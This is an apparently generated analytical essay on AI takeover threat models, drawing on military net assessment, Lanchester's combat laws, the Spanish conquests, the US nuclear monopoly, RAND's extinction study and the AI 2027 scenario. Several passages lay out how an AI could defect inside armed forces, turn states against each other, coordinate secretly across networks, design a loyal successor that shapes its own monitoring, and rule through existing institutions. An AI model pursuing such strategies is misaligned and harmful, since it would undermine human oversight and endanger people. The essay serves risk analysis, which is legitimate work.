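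Strategies that take years are still hard for AI to learn, because a company cannot run the same decade thousands of times to see which decisions worked, and simulating a decade helps only if the simulation resembles the real one. This may be why AI is still much better as an engineer than as a chief executive, as Barak and Edelman predicted. But the difference may be temporary, since AI forecasters closed most of a large gap with professionals in less than a year.

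Grace's point about access has also weakened in practice. She suggested that people might deny AI systems the standing they need to gain power. In Andon Labs' test, each AI-run business had a US bank account and a debit card, and could take payments and start more agents. The money still belonged to Andon Labs, which could close the accounts, so the models could use these resources but did not have secure control over them.

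## Military net assessment and the arithmetic of combat

An army without enough fuel for its tanks is weaker than its tank count suggests, just as a company is weaker than its bank balance suggests if its owner can close the account. Military analysts have long looked for better measures of strength than the size of an arsenal. Their methods can also help assess how much AI's advantages would matter against opponents who fight back.

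### Comparing whole positions

Andrew Marshall, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argued in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966) that a country's military power means something only in relation to a particular opponent. Most published estimates, however, were lists of soldiers, ships and divisions. Marshall considered such lists an evasion because they do not show how a war between the two sides would go. In 1940, for example, Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that were about as large and well equipped as its own.

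Marshall doubted that military power produces a consistent ranking. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A is not necessarily stronger than C. For example, drones might beat tanks and jammers might beat drones, but tanks could drive over the jammers. If power works like this, there is no single scale on which an AI must surpass humanity, and an AI that could beat several opponents might still lose to a weaker one with the right equipment.

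Marshall later directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for more than forty years. Net assessment compares two rivals' whole military positions, including their asymmetries and likely responses. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, compares the "net" in the name to the "net" in net profit. An assessor sets the rival's actions against one's own, much as a company subtracts its costs from its revenue. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, names four parts of the method: trends over decades, each side's doctrine (how it intends to fight), the asymmetries between them, and scenarios, which analysts often play out as war games.

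Applied to AI, the method would add two columns to the usual list of advantages.

| AI's advantage | What else it needs | How opponents might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fast thinking | Vehicles, factories and supplies that keep up | Cut its communications, or force it to wait |
| Many copies | Chips, electricity and machines to control | Shut down data centres, or run copies of their own |
| No fatigue | Spare parts, and people or robots to fit them | Attack its supplies |
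| Skills shared between copies | Working communications | Find a flaw that all the copies share |

An assessor would then ask whether the opponents would respond in these ways. Marshall complained that analysts treated governments as rational individuals when they are complicated bureaucracies. He also noticed that military planners tend to copy their rivals, buying bombers when the other side does, even if air defences would be more useful. Governments facing a hostile AI might likewise buy more AI when disconnecting some of the AI they already have would protect them better.

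Secrecy makes these comparisons harder. Bracken describes how RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because very few people knew that Soviet bombers had unreliable engines and that many would have broken down over the Arctic. Analysts could overestimate an AI system in the same way if only its developer, or only the system itself, knew its worst weakness.

### Lanchester's laws

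Net assessment depends heavily on judgement, but analysts can calculate parts of it. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the course of a battle during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the best known of them. Suppose a red force has R units and a green force has G. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The losses are then

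dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result gives

rR² − gG² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, the winner is the side with the larger product of unit effectiveness and the square of its number of units. The difference between the two sides' products stays constant during the battle and determines how many of the winner's units survive. The number of units is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins because 2² is more than 3.

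The square law assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy unit. If the fighting consists of separate duels, as with swords in a narrow pass, extra soldiers have to wait their turn. Losses on each side then depend only on the number of duels and how good each side is at winning them, so dR/dG = g/r, and rR − gG stays constant. This is the linear law, in which numbers and quality count equally. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire, and the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and to modern indirect fire, such as artillery aimed at an area.

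In January 2026 RAND published a study by Burdette and colleagues, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. One of its examples, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* retells it, sets 300 advanced autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. The last row of the table shows a variation in which the drones arrive in two equal waves.

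| How they fight | Jets' strength | Drones' strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together (square law) | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 950² = 902,500 | Drones win with 304 left |
| Separate duels (linear law) | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 950 | Jets win with 194 left |
| Square law, two waves of drones | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 475² = 225,625 per wave | Jets win with 200 left |

The swarm wins only if all the drones can fight at once, though ScienceBlog writes that it wins every time. The article also describes the jets as killing nine drones for every jet lost. If that ratio held throughout the battle, the linear law would apply and the jets would win. Under the square law, the jets are so outnumbered that they destroy only about 2.8 drones per loss at the start, and fewer later. The drones' margin is also thin, since 900 of them would only have drawn.

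RAND took the ninefold figure from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled it. The real contest also depended on Germany's shortages of fuel, engines and trained pilots, and on Allied pilots learning to attack the jets during take-off and landing. RAND suggests that ninefold is about the largest quality advantage anyone can expect over a sophisticated opponent. That limit may be too low for an AI far beyond human engineering, and cancelling a hundredfold advantage would take ten times the numbers.

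AI also makes large forces cheaper. The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so a country could buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters for the same money. That would cancel a 22-fold quality advantage under the square law but only a 4.7-fold one under the linear law. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces.

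### What copying adds

The numbers in Lanchester's equations are of units that can shoot and be shot at. The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation would add nothing to R unless they controlled weapons. Without more weapons, they could only make the existing ones more effective, and effectiveness, unlike the number of units, isn't squared. Making every drone ten times as effective is worth about as much as 3.2 times as many drones.

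Copying matters most where pilots are the bottleneck. An air force needs years to train a pilot, while a copy of an AI can fly each new drone as it leaves the factory. The RAND study notes that such aircraft could sit in storage for years, like missiles, because no pilots need to fly them to stay in practice. Factory output then limits the size of the force. If a force loses a tenth of its drones every day and receives 100 new ones, it settles at about 1,000 drones whether it began with 500 or 5,000. An AI without factories would have to take over existing weapons or get people to supply them, and its opponents could put AI pilots in their own drones as well.

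Large numbers can also overwhelm a defence. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, combines Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations, which the naval analyst Wayne Hughes devised for missile battles between ships. In a simple version, a defence can stop a fixed number of missiles in each volley and the rest hit. If it can stop 80, a volley of 100 scores 20 hits and a volley of 200 scores 120, so doubling the attack produces six times as many hits. Russia's attacks on Ukraine with Shahed drones, which cost about $30,000 each, also became more effective as the attacks grew larger, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient*.

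### How well the equations fit real battles

Lanchester's basic equations leave out reinforcements, weather, equipment failures, mistakes and luck. Marshall also objected that combat calculations of this kind tend to assume both sides handle their forces equally well. In real wars one side often handles them much worse.

The historical evidence for Lanchester's laws is weak. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but he had no daily figures for Japanese losses to check it against. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes later tested the laws on detailed records of the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and the basic laws all fitted about equally badly. An earlier RAND report, *Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975), is about such problems of data and method.

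Using the square law to predict the outcome of a war with AI would therefore be a mistake. The equations are more useful for identifying a prediction's assumptions. Anyone who expects a larger force of copies to win has to say what those copies control, whether they can all fight at once, and how fast lost machines can be replaced.

### Hiding, command and cyber defence

The other three competitions in the RAND study are hiding versus finding, central versus local command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. In each, AI strengthens both sides, and the study assesses which side gains more.

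Many analysts expect AI to make battlefields transparent by combining data from satellites, radar and drones. The RAND team expects AI to help forces hide at least as much as it helps them find others. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), an article in War on the Rocks, had already argued that technologies of misdirection were winning. It introduced the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that militaries are now developing and using generative AI for this purpose.

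Cheap decoys can keep up with better sensors. Suppose an army hides 10 missile launchers among 990 decoys. A system that recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 5% of decoys for launchers will flag about 58 objects, of which 9 are launchers. If AI improves those rates to 99% and 1%, half of the flagged objects are launchers. But if the army then increases its decoys tenfold, only 9% of the flagged objects are launchers. An attacker with plenty of missiles could still fire at everything flagged, so decoys work best when the attacker's missiles are scarce or a single surviving launcher is enough to retaliate.

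The RAND analysts add that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. This is a weaker protection than it sounds, because an army can often manage with an approximate answer. Their stronger point is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

The same point explains why the study expects armies to keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them. It does not expect AI to shift control to a single brilliant commander or to fully independent swarms. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, and making either one smarter doesn't change that. An AI with millions of copies would have the same problem whenever its opponents jammed communications.

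In cyber conflict, an attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code. The RAND team thinks AI could reduce this advantage by writing software with far fewer flaws. But AI defenders are also targets, and an attacker who took over the AI that monitors a network would gain access to the whole network.

### Why better and faster decisions may gain little

People expect AI to bring better and faster decisions in war, as well as better weapons. The political scientist Alex Weisiger considers the value of such decisions in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He expects the first country with human-level AI to gain real military advantages, but smaller than many people assume.

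His first reason is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, even a perfect strategist will run into the defence half the time. People are bad at behaving randomly, so an AI might find patterns in a general's choices, but it would find none in coin tosses. The 50% holds only while the attacker is limited to those two roads. A strategist who discovers a third, or invents a way to fly over the defence, can do better.

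Famous strategic successes were gambles. Germany's plan in 1940 depended on sending its main attack through the Ardennes forest while the Allies moved north. Had French and British generals recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger argues that an AI might find the best available gamble, but that it could still fail.

Weisiger points out that modern firepower destroys any large group of soldiers in the open, so armies spread out, hide and defend in depth, giving up ground to gain time. An AI could find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but those might still be very heavy. He thinks AI could most clearly outdo people in cyber conflict, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. The most important systems are often "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks. The Stuxnet computer worm crossed an air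 gap and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, but an AI could not count on doing the same.

Weisiger thinks speed would help more, because swarms of fast drones might overwhelm defences that stop human attackers. But an effective new weapon becomes the enemy's main target, and both sides in Ukraine responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that drones had not given either side a decisive edge because many of the parts were commercial, so each side quickly copied the other's ideas. An AI-equipped army would also lose machines constantly, and the pace of resupply would limit it however quickly it made decisions.

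Headquarters may also gain little from faster planning. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the willingness to say no has replaced time as the scarcest resource there. If so, AI that produces more plans only adds to the number that someone has to reject.

Weisiger's last reason is that a victor may still fail to control the country it has defeated. The United States defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. AI-written propaganda might make this harder, because people who suspected that a message came from a foreign AI could become more determined to resist. The argument is strong for conquerors who need the population to obey them, but it does not apply to an AI that could run its own power stations and factories and had no use for the people.

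### How armies use what they have

The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied past battles and reached a conclusion close to Weisiger's. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, he argued that since 1900, how armies use their forces has mattered more than their numbers or technology. He called the successful methods the "modern system": cover, concealment, dispersion, small units that move independently while others suppress the enemy's fire, and defences in depth with reserves behind them.

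In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked German positions in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks after an enormous aerial bombardment. They advanced in exposed masses against a deep defence, lost several hundred tanks and failed to break through. In the Gulf War of 1991, American forces with advanced weapons destroyed a large Iraqi army and suffered very few losses. US Marines in tanks designed around 1960 also had very low losses, which suggests that advanced weapons alone don't explain the result. Biddle argues that the Iraqis prepared their positions badly, and that such mistakes lead to heavier losses against modern weapons than against older ones.

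If this is right, AI would widen the gap between well-prepared and badly prepared defenders more than it would help attackers in general. A government's safety would then depend heavily on routine preparations such as backups, manual controls and practised emergency plans. But both sides in Biddle's cases were human, and their technology differed by a few decades at most, so the cases can't show whether good methods would still compensate for a gap of a century.

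### Breakthroughs that could upset the balance

Such a gap is the main worry of Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security officials. Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy cannot find them all and so cannot prevent retaliation. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the next decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate, and detection technology would be far ahead of anything the designers of today's submarines planned for. No such breakthrough has happened, and the paper presents this scenario as an illustration.

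Weisiger replies that nuclear weapons would still protect the countries that have them, because a single surviving missile could do intolerable harm. An attacker with a 95% chance of finding and sinking each of four submarines would have only an 81% chance of sinking all four if the attempts were independent. But a breakthrough in sensing that exposed one submarine would probably expose the others. The attacker would also have to strike them all at nearly the same time, along with any missiles on land and in the air.

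The attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Governments can prepare for this too. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. Such arrangements make a disarming attack less attractive, but letting commanders launch without a fresh order increases the risk of a launch by mistake.

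AI could make nuclear war more likely even if the weapons stayed safely hidden. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND worried that better intelligence analysis might convince countries their nuclear forces had become vulnerable. A government that believed this might take drastic steps. Pruet and colleagues describe a related danger between a country that leads in AI and one that is permanently behind. The weaker country has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it may prefer to strike the leader's AI programme first if they arrive suddenly and bring a decisive advantage.

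They also suggest that AI could plan further ahead than its opponents. Some moves look good for several steps before turning out badly, so a side that can see eight steps ahead could set traps for one that sees five. Barak and Edelman expected this kind of plan to fail in an unpredictable world. Such planning should work better in logistics, where distances and capacities are known, than in politics.

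The most general threat is faster invention. In Ukraine, each side had time to copy or counter the other's innovations. Suppose defenders need six weeks to counter any new weapon. An attacker who produces one every six weeks has about one uncountered weapon at a time, while an attacker who produces one every week has about six. Secrecy would lengthen the defenders' delay, and Pruet and colleagues point out that an AI might make discoveries inside a data centre with nothing for outsiders to observe.

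Weapons still have to reach the battlefield, which gives defenders some time. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary interviewed for the paper, compares armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Physical production is also slow. By June 2026 Iranian missiles had destroyed one of the US Air Force's E-3 early warning aircraft, leaving 15, and replacements were still years away. An AI that could shorten such delays for itself but not its opponents would have a much larger advantage than one that only designed better aircraft. The E-3's destruction also shows that a weaker side can do expensive damage with fairly cheap weapons, although Iran came nowhere near defeating the United States.

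### An opponent inside the armed forces

These studies are mostly about two states, each with its own territory, weapons and AI. But an AI that turned against people might already be at work inside the armed forces of several states, which would change both the arithmetic of combat and the logic of deterrence.

In Lanchester's equations, a unit that changes sides counts twice, because one force loses it and the other gains it. Suppose two forces of 1,000 drones each are evenly matched, and 100 of one side's drones switch sides. The forces are now 900 and 1,100, and under the square law the larger force wins with 632 drones left. If those 100 drones instead fought the remaining 900 alone, they would lose almost at once. An AI with a small share of a country's weapons would therefore do far better by joining an outside attack, or by making two countries fight each other, than by rebelling openly.

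Several of Weisiger's reasons for doubt also become weaker. An AI that helps plan a country's defence doesn't have to guess which road the defenders will guard, and it won't be fooled by decoys if it positioned them itself. An AI that runs on an isolated military network is already inside the air gap.

Nuclear deterrence would be much less effective against an AI, since it works by threatening something the enemy values. An AI may not care about cities, and its copies may run in data centres inside the state it has betrayed. Governments could threaten the chips and power stations it needs, but destroying them would damage their own economies. They would also have to cooperate with rivals while each feared that switching off its own military AI would leave it exposed to the others.

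People would keep some advantages in this situation. An AI inside an army depends on that army's mechanics, fuel and electricity until it can replace them. Different countries use different models on separate networks, so the AI systems would have to coordinate across them in secret. Military habits of secrecy and divided authority, which often frustrate net assessors, would make this coordination harder.

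How much protection this gives depends on how closely people supervise the systems and whether they could fight without them. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) raises the question of how people will keep control of a war that AI fights at machine speed. The Pentagon created an office in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 only three of the office's ten posts were filled (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Armed forces could measure their dependence by switching off their AI systems without warning during exercises. A hostile AI would find it hard to disable a unit from within if the unit still performed nearly as well after a week without these systems. If the unit stopped working within an hour, it would already depend on AI for much of its power to resist.

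## Historical conquests and takeover scenarios

An AI inside an army might do better by helping one human side defeat another than by rebelling alone. In a similar way, small groups of Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires between 1519 and 1533, largely by turning some of each empire's millions of subjects against their rulers. If conquest often works like this, an AI would not have to be stronger than all its potential opponents combined, because some of them would fight on its side.

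### Three small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, made this argument in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He compares Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who led Portugal's expansion in the Indian Ocean.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own force | About 500 men in 1519, 1,000 by 1521 | 168 men in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
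| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Trading ports |
| Local help | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final siege | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Local allies in many battles |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | Before he arrived, along with a civil war | None of importance |

Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for months. He then had to leave the capital, Tenochtitlan, to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. It was twice the size of his own, and he recruited its survivors. In mid-1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with a far larger army of allies and captured the city. Pizarro arranged a meeting with the emperor Atahualpa, ambushed his escort and captured him. Albuquerque also fought large and wealthy empires, but he aimed to seize ports from which Portugal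 could control trade, not to conquer the empires entirely.

Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that this plan was complete by 1513. Albuquerque's attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year, and spices continued to reach Europe through the Red Sea. Spain's victory in Peru also took longer than the capture of the emperor suggests, since an Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

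The figures for Mexico come mostly from Spanish accounts. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a university history journal, Gardiner warns that the writers recast the conquest as a just war. They also had reasons to exaggerate the number of their enemies and play down the help they received.

### Weapons and experience

Kokotajlo doesn't think the invaders' better weapons explain their victory. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he noted that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that most of the fighting was with swords. Before reading the histories, he had guessed in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that steel armour would matter most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave this exact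 ranking only a 20% chance. He then learned that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

He attributes the rest of the advantage to strategy and diplomacy, learned through experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while nobody in Peru had dealt with Europeans. The historian Matthew Restall supports part of this in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), where he argues that capturing rulers and recruiting local allies were routine Spanish methods by then, and that Cortés was less exceptional than his legend suggests.

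An AI would have no experience of conquest, though Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. The comparison is weakest on this point, because the conquistadors learned from decades of earlier expeditions, including failed ones, and an AI whose first attempt failed might not get a second.

### Epidemics and allies

In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett objected that Old World diseases were the main reason Europeans could conquer the Aztecs and Incas. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 1800s, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to these diseases.

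Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that even if an epidemic cut an empire's strength by 90%, this would explain little when the empire was 10,000 times the size of the invading force. For a time he limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. Albuquerque's case is the only one without an epidemic, and also the only one in which nobody conquered an empire. The 90% calculation assumes that strength falls in proportion to population, but a society whose commanders and officials have died may hardly function.

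The order of events in Mexico gives a better idea of what disease contributed. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the Spaniards sent to arrest Cortés, after he had captured Moctezuma. Cortés lost the capital before the epidemic reached it and retook it after smallpox had killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the defenders. So surprise and deception were enough to seize the emperor, but not to hold the city. Cortés also had many more allies the second time, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to disease.

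Another objection is based on those allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1% or less of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The rest were mostly people with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, such as the Tlaxcalans, whom the Aztecs had tried for decades to subdue. Restall names disease and the divisions among native peoples as the Spaniards' two great allies.

Kokotajlo replied, in a comment on Grace's reading group, that an AI could have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. In his talk he described conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. If a force of 500 doubled with each victory, it would reach 128,000 after eight. With a 90% chance of winning each battle, it would win all eight 43%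 of the time, but with an 80% chance it would do so only 17% of the time. A modest advantage in each battle can therefore decide whether a small force conquers everything or is defeated early.

The Spaniards also governed through people they had defeated. Commenters on the talk pointed out that the Spaniards left most local rulers in place at first and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. An AI might likewise rule through existing ministries and companies without replacing the people in them.

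The reply about allies is convincing about recruitment but less so about what happens afterwards. Unlike the Tlaxcalans with the Spaniards, a government that won a war with an AI's help could shut the AI down, provided it did not by then rely on the AI for its own defence.

### Conquests that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases to suit the argument. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar stories from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. This is some evidence that such successes were common, but it cannot show how often similar attempts failed. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

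Other expeditions met opponents they could not subdue. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men. He died without conquering anything, and only about half of his men reached Mexico in 1543. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and kept much of their land for another three centuries. Portugal lost its king and most of an army in Morocco in 1578.

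De Soto had the same kind of weapons as Pizarro and had seen his methods, but he had no empire to take over. The Aztecs and Incas had capitals, officials and subjects used to paying tribute, so whoever seized power could use much of the existing system of government. The Mapuche had no single ruler whose capture would have given the Spanish control of the rest. By the same logic, an AI would find it easier to take over a society in which a few computer systems ran most things than one in which authority was widely dispersed.

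### How much a technological lead is worth

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a modest lead could be enough for world domination even if AI progress was gradual and shared among many projects. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He thought that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was before.

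A project could gain such a lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology secret because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out designs and expertise, but Kokotajlo expected one AI company to be much better at keeping secrets than a whole economy. He estimated a more than 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

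Kokotajlo later added a note that the argument "made a big mistake". He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 100 discoveries a year and the leader has made 100 that its rivals lack, which puts them a year behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the field produces 1,000 discoveries a year, and the same 100 discoveries amount to a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 discoveries that its rivals lack.

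Whether faster progress widens the leader's advantage depends on where its discoveries come from. If every project relied only on its own work, a follower a year behind would stay a year behind, and the gap in ability would widen as both sped up. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from published work, its rivals speed up almost as soon as it does, and most of its lead in time disappears.

Kokotajlo still thought a lead could be decisive if enough research stayed secret, for example if about 30% of the strategically important work took place inside one company. He also thought such a company, perhaps already controlled by its AI, was more likely to capture a government through lobbying than to defeat one in a war.

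### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it did not use this lead to dominate the world. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up, even with spies inside the American bomb project.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares a lead in superintelligence to the early American nuclear monopoly. He writes that the United States could have attacked and won automatically, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted in 1947, but held back for moral reasons.

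The United States probably would not have won so easily. It had only about 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. A member of Grace's reading group had similarly pointed out that the Soviet Union recovered from enormous losses of territory, soldiers and factories in 1941 and 1942.

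During the monopoly, then, the leader had a revolutionary weapon but not enough copies of it. An AI that invented such a weapon would also have to manufacture it in quantity before its rivals caught up. The monopoly is weaker evidence of whether an AI would show the same restraint. Another member of the group noted that the United States would not have accepted a 50% risk of its own destruction for an equal chance of ruling the world, whereas an AI might. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found it hard to do so.

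### RAND's study of extinction

No historical case involves a nonhuman conqueror, so researchers also write scenarios, which describe an imagined path to takeover step by step. A scenario can show that a path is conceivable or that it is missing a step, but not how likely the path is, because a consistent story can still be very improbable.

In 2025 a team of three at RAND studied how AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by working out what an AI could do with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and counted only the death of the entire species as extinction.

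Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but thought causing extinction this way would be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but a deliberate, hidden effort to release much stronger greenhouse gases might not. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible to bring about.

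The team found that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if any of them was missing:

- The goal of causing extinction.
- Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- The ability to keep going without people once society began to collapse.

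Speed and copying might help with all of these except the first, but they provide none of them directly; for example, thinking a million times faster than a person does not give an AI a chemical plant.

Critics replied that the study should have started with how an AI might take control, because that would probably come first. Rulers seldom gain power by killing all their subjects. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about 9 million. Once in control, an AI could pursue its other goals at its own pace.

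The Dutch example makes surrender look too easy. Germany had already defeated much of the Dutch army, and Britain fought on after bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in 1940 and 1941. But the critics are right about the order of events, which changes what RAND's list implies. An AI that already governed could have people build the robots and power stations that would later let it do without human help. While gaining power, it would need the first two abilities only in part, and it would need the fourth only at the end. The critics also objected that a more capable AI need not limit itself to the three threats RAND examined.

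### An AI victory, step by step

The best-known scenario of a complete takeover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a situation, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate its research during 2027. In one ending, the company slows down and people stay in control, while in the other, the AI takes over.

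The table separates what the AI's speed and numbers contribute to each step of the second ending from what people contribute.

| Step | Speed, copies or endurance | Access, trust or human mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people | The company gives them its chips |
| The company finds signs that the AI is working against it | People cannot keep up with its research | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it |
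| The AI designs a successor loyal to itself | It does the research before anyone understands it | Its successor helps design the monitoring |
| The successor gains political influence | It advises many officials at once | Officials trust it and come to depend on it |
| The United States and China arm themselves | It designs weapons and factories quickly | Both governments suspend rules, and workers build the factories |
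| The two countries' AI systems make a secret deal | Little | Governments accept a treaty they cannot check |
| The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | It has robots in enormous numbers | People have already given it their land and industry |

Early in the story, the AIs' advantage comes mostly from their speed and number of copies, and even that advantage has limits. At one early stage, the company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before because the experiments need more chips than the company has.

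Later steps depend mainly on people. The committee keeps using the suspect AI because a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and two members could have reversed the result by changing their votes. At the end of 2027 the successor decides against a coup because people could probably still switch it off. AI 2027 also notes that the story would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Endurance matters mostly because it lets the AI wait until people can no longer resist.

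The story is improbable because all seven steps have to happen, and each added detail can only lower its probability, even though it makes the scenario more vivid. But a different sequence could lead to the same result, so takeover could be more likely than this one story. The writers compare predicting an AI more capable than themselves to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Scenarios are more informative when someone changes one assumption and follows the consequences. The original scenario assumes that one company dominates AI in the United States. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the same organisation, AI Futures Project, gives that company two strong rivals only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead by early 2026. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also use scenarios to test policies, which Lawfare calls "scenario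 scrutiny". Their roadmap *AI 2040* works through a plan for the United States and China to make their AI research much more transparent to each other.

### Numbers and geopolitics in Karnofsky's scenario

Karnofsky's scenario for 2036 relies much more on AI copies. Hundreds of millions of them do research and earn money, find somewhere safe from shutdown, and turn on humanity. In 2022, a critic doubted that anyone could put so many new workers to use within a year, because somebody would have to organise them and their inventions would need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval before they earned anything.

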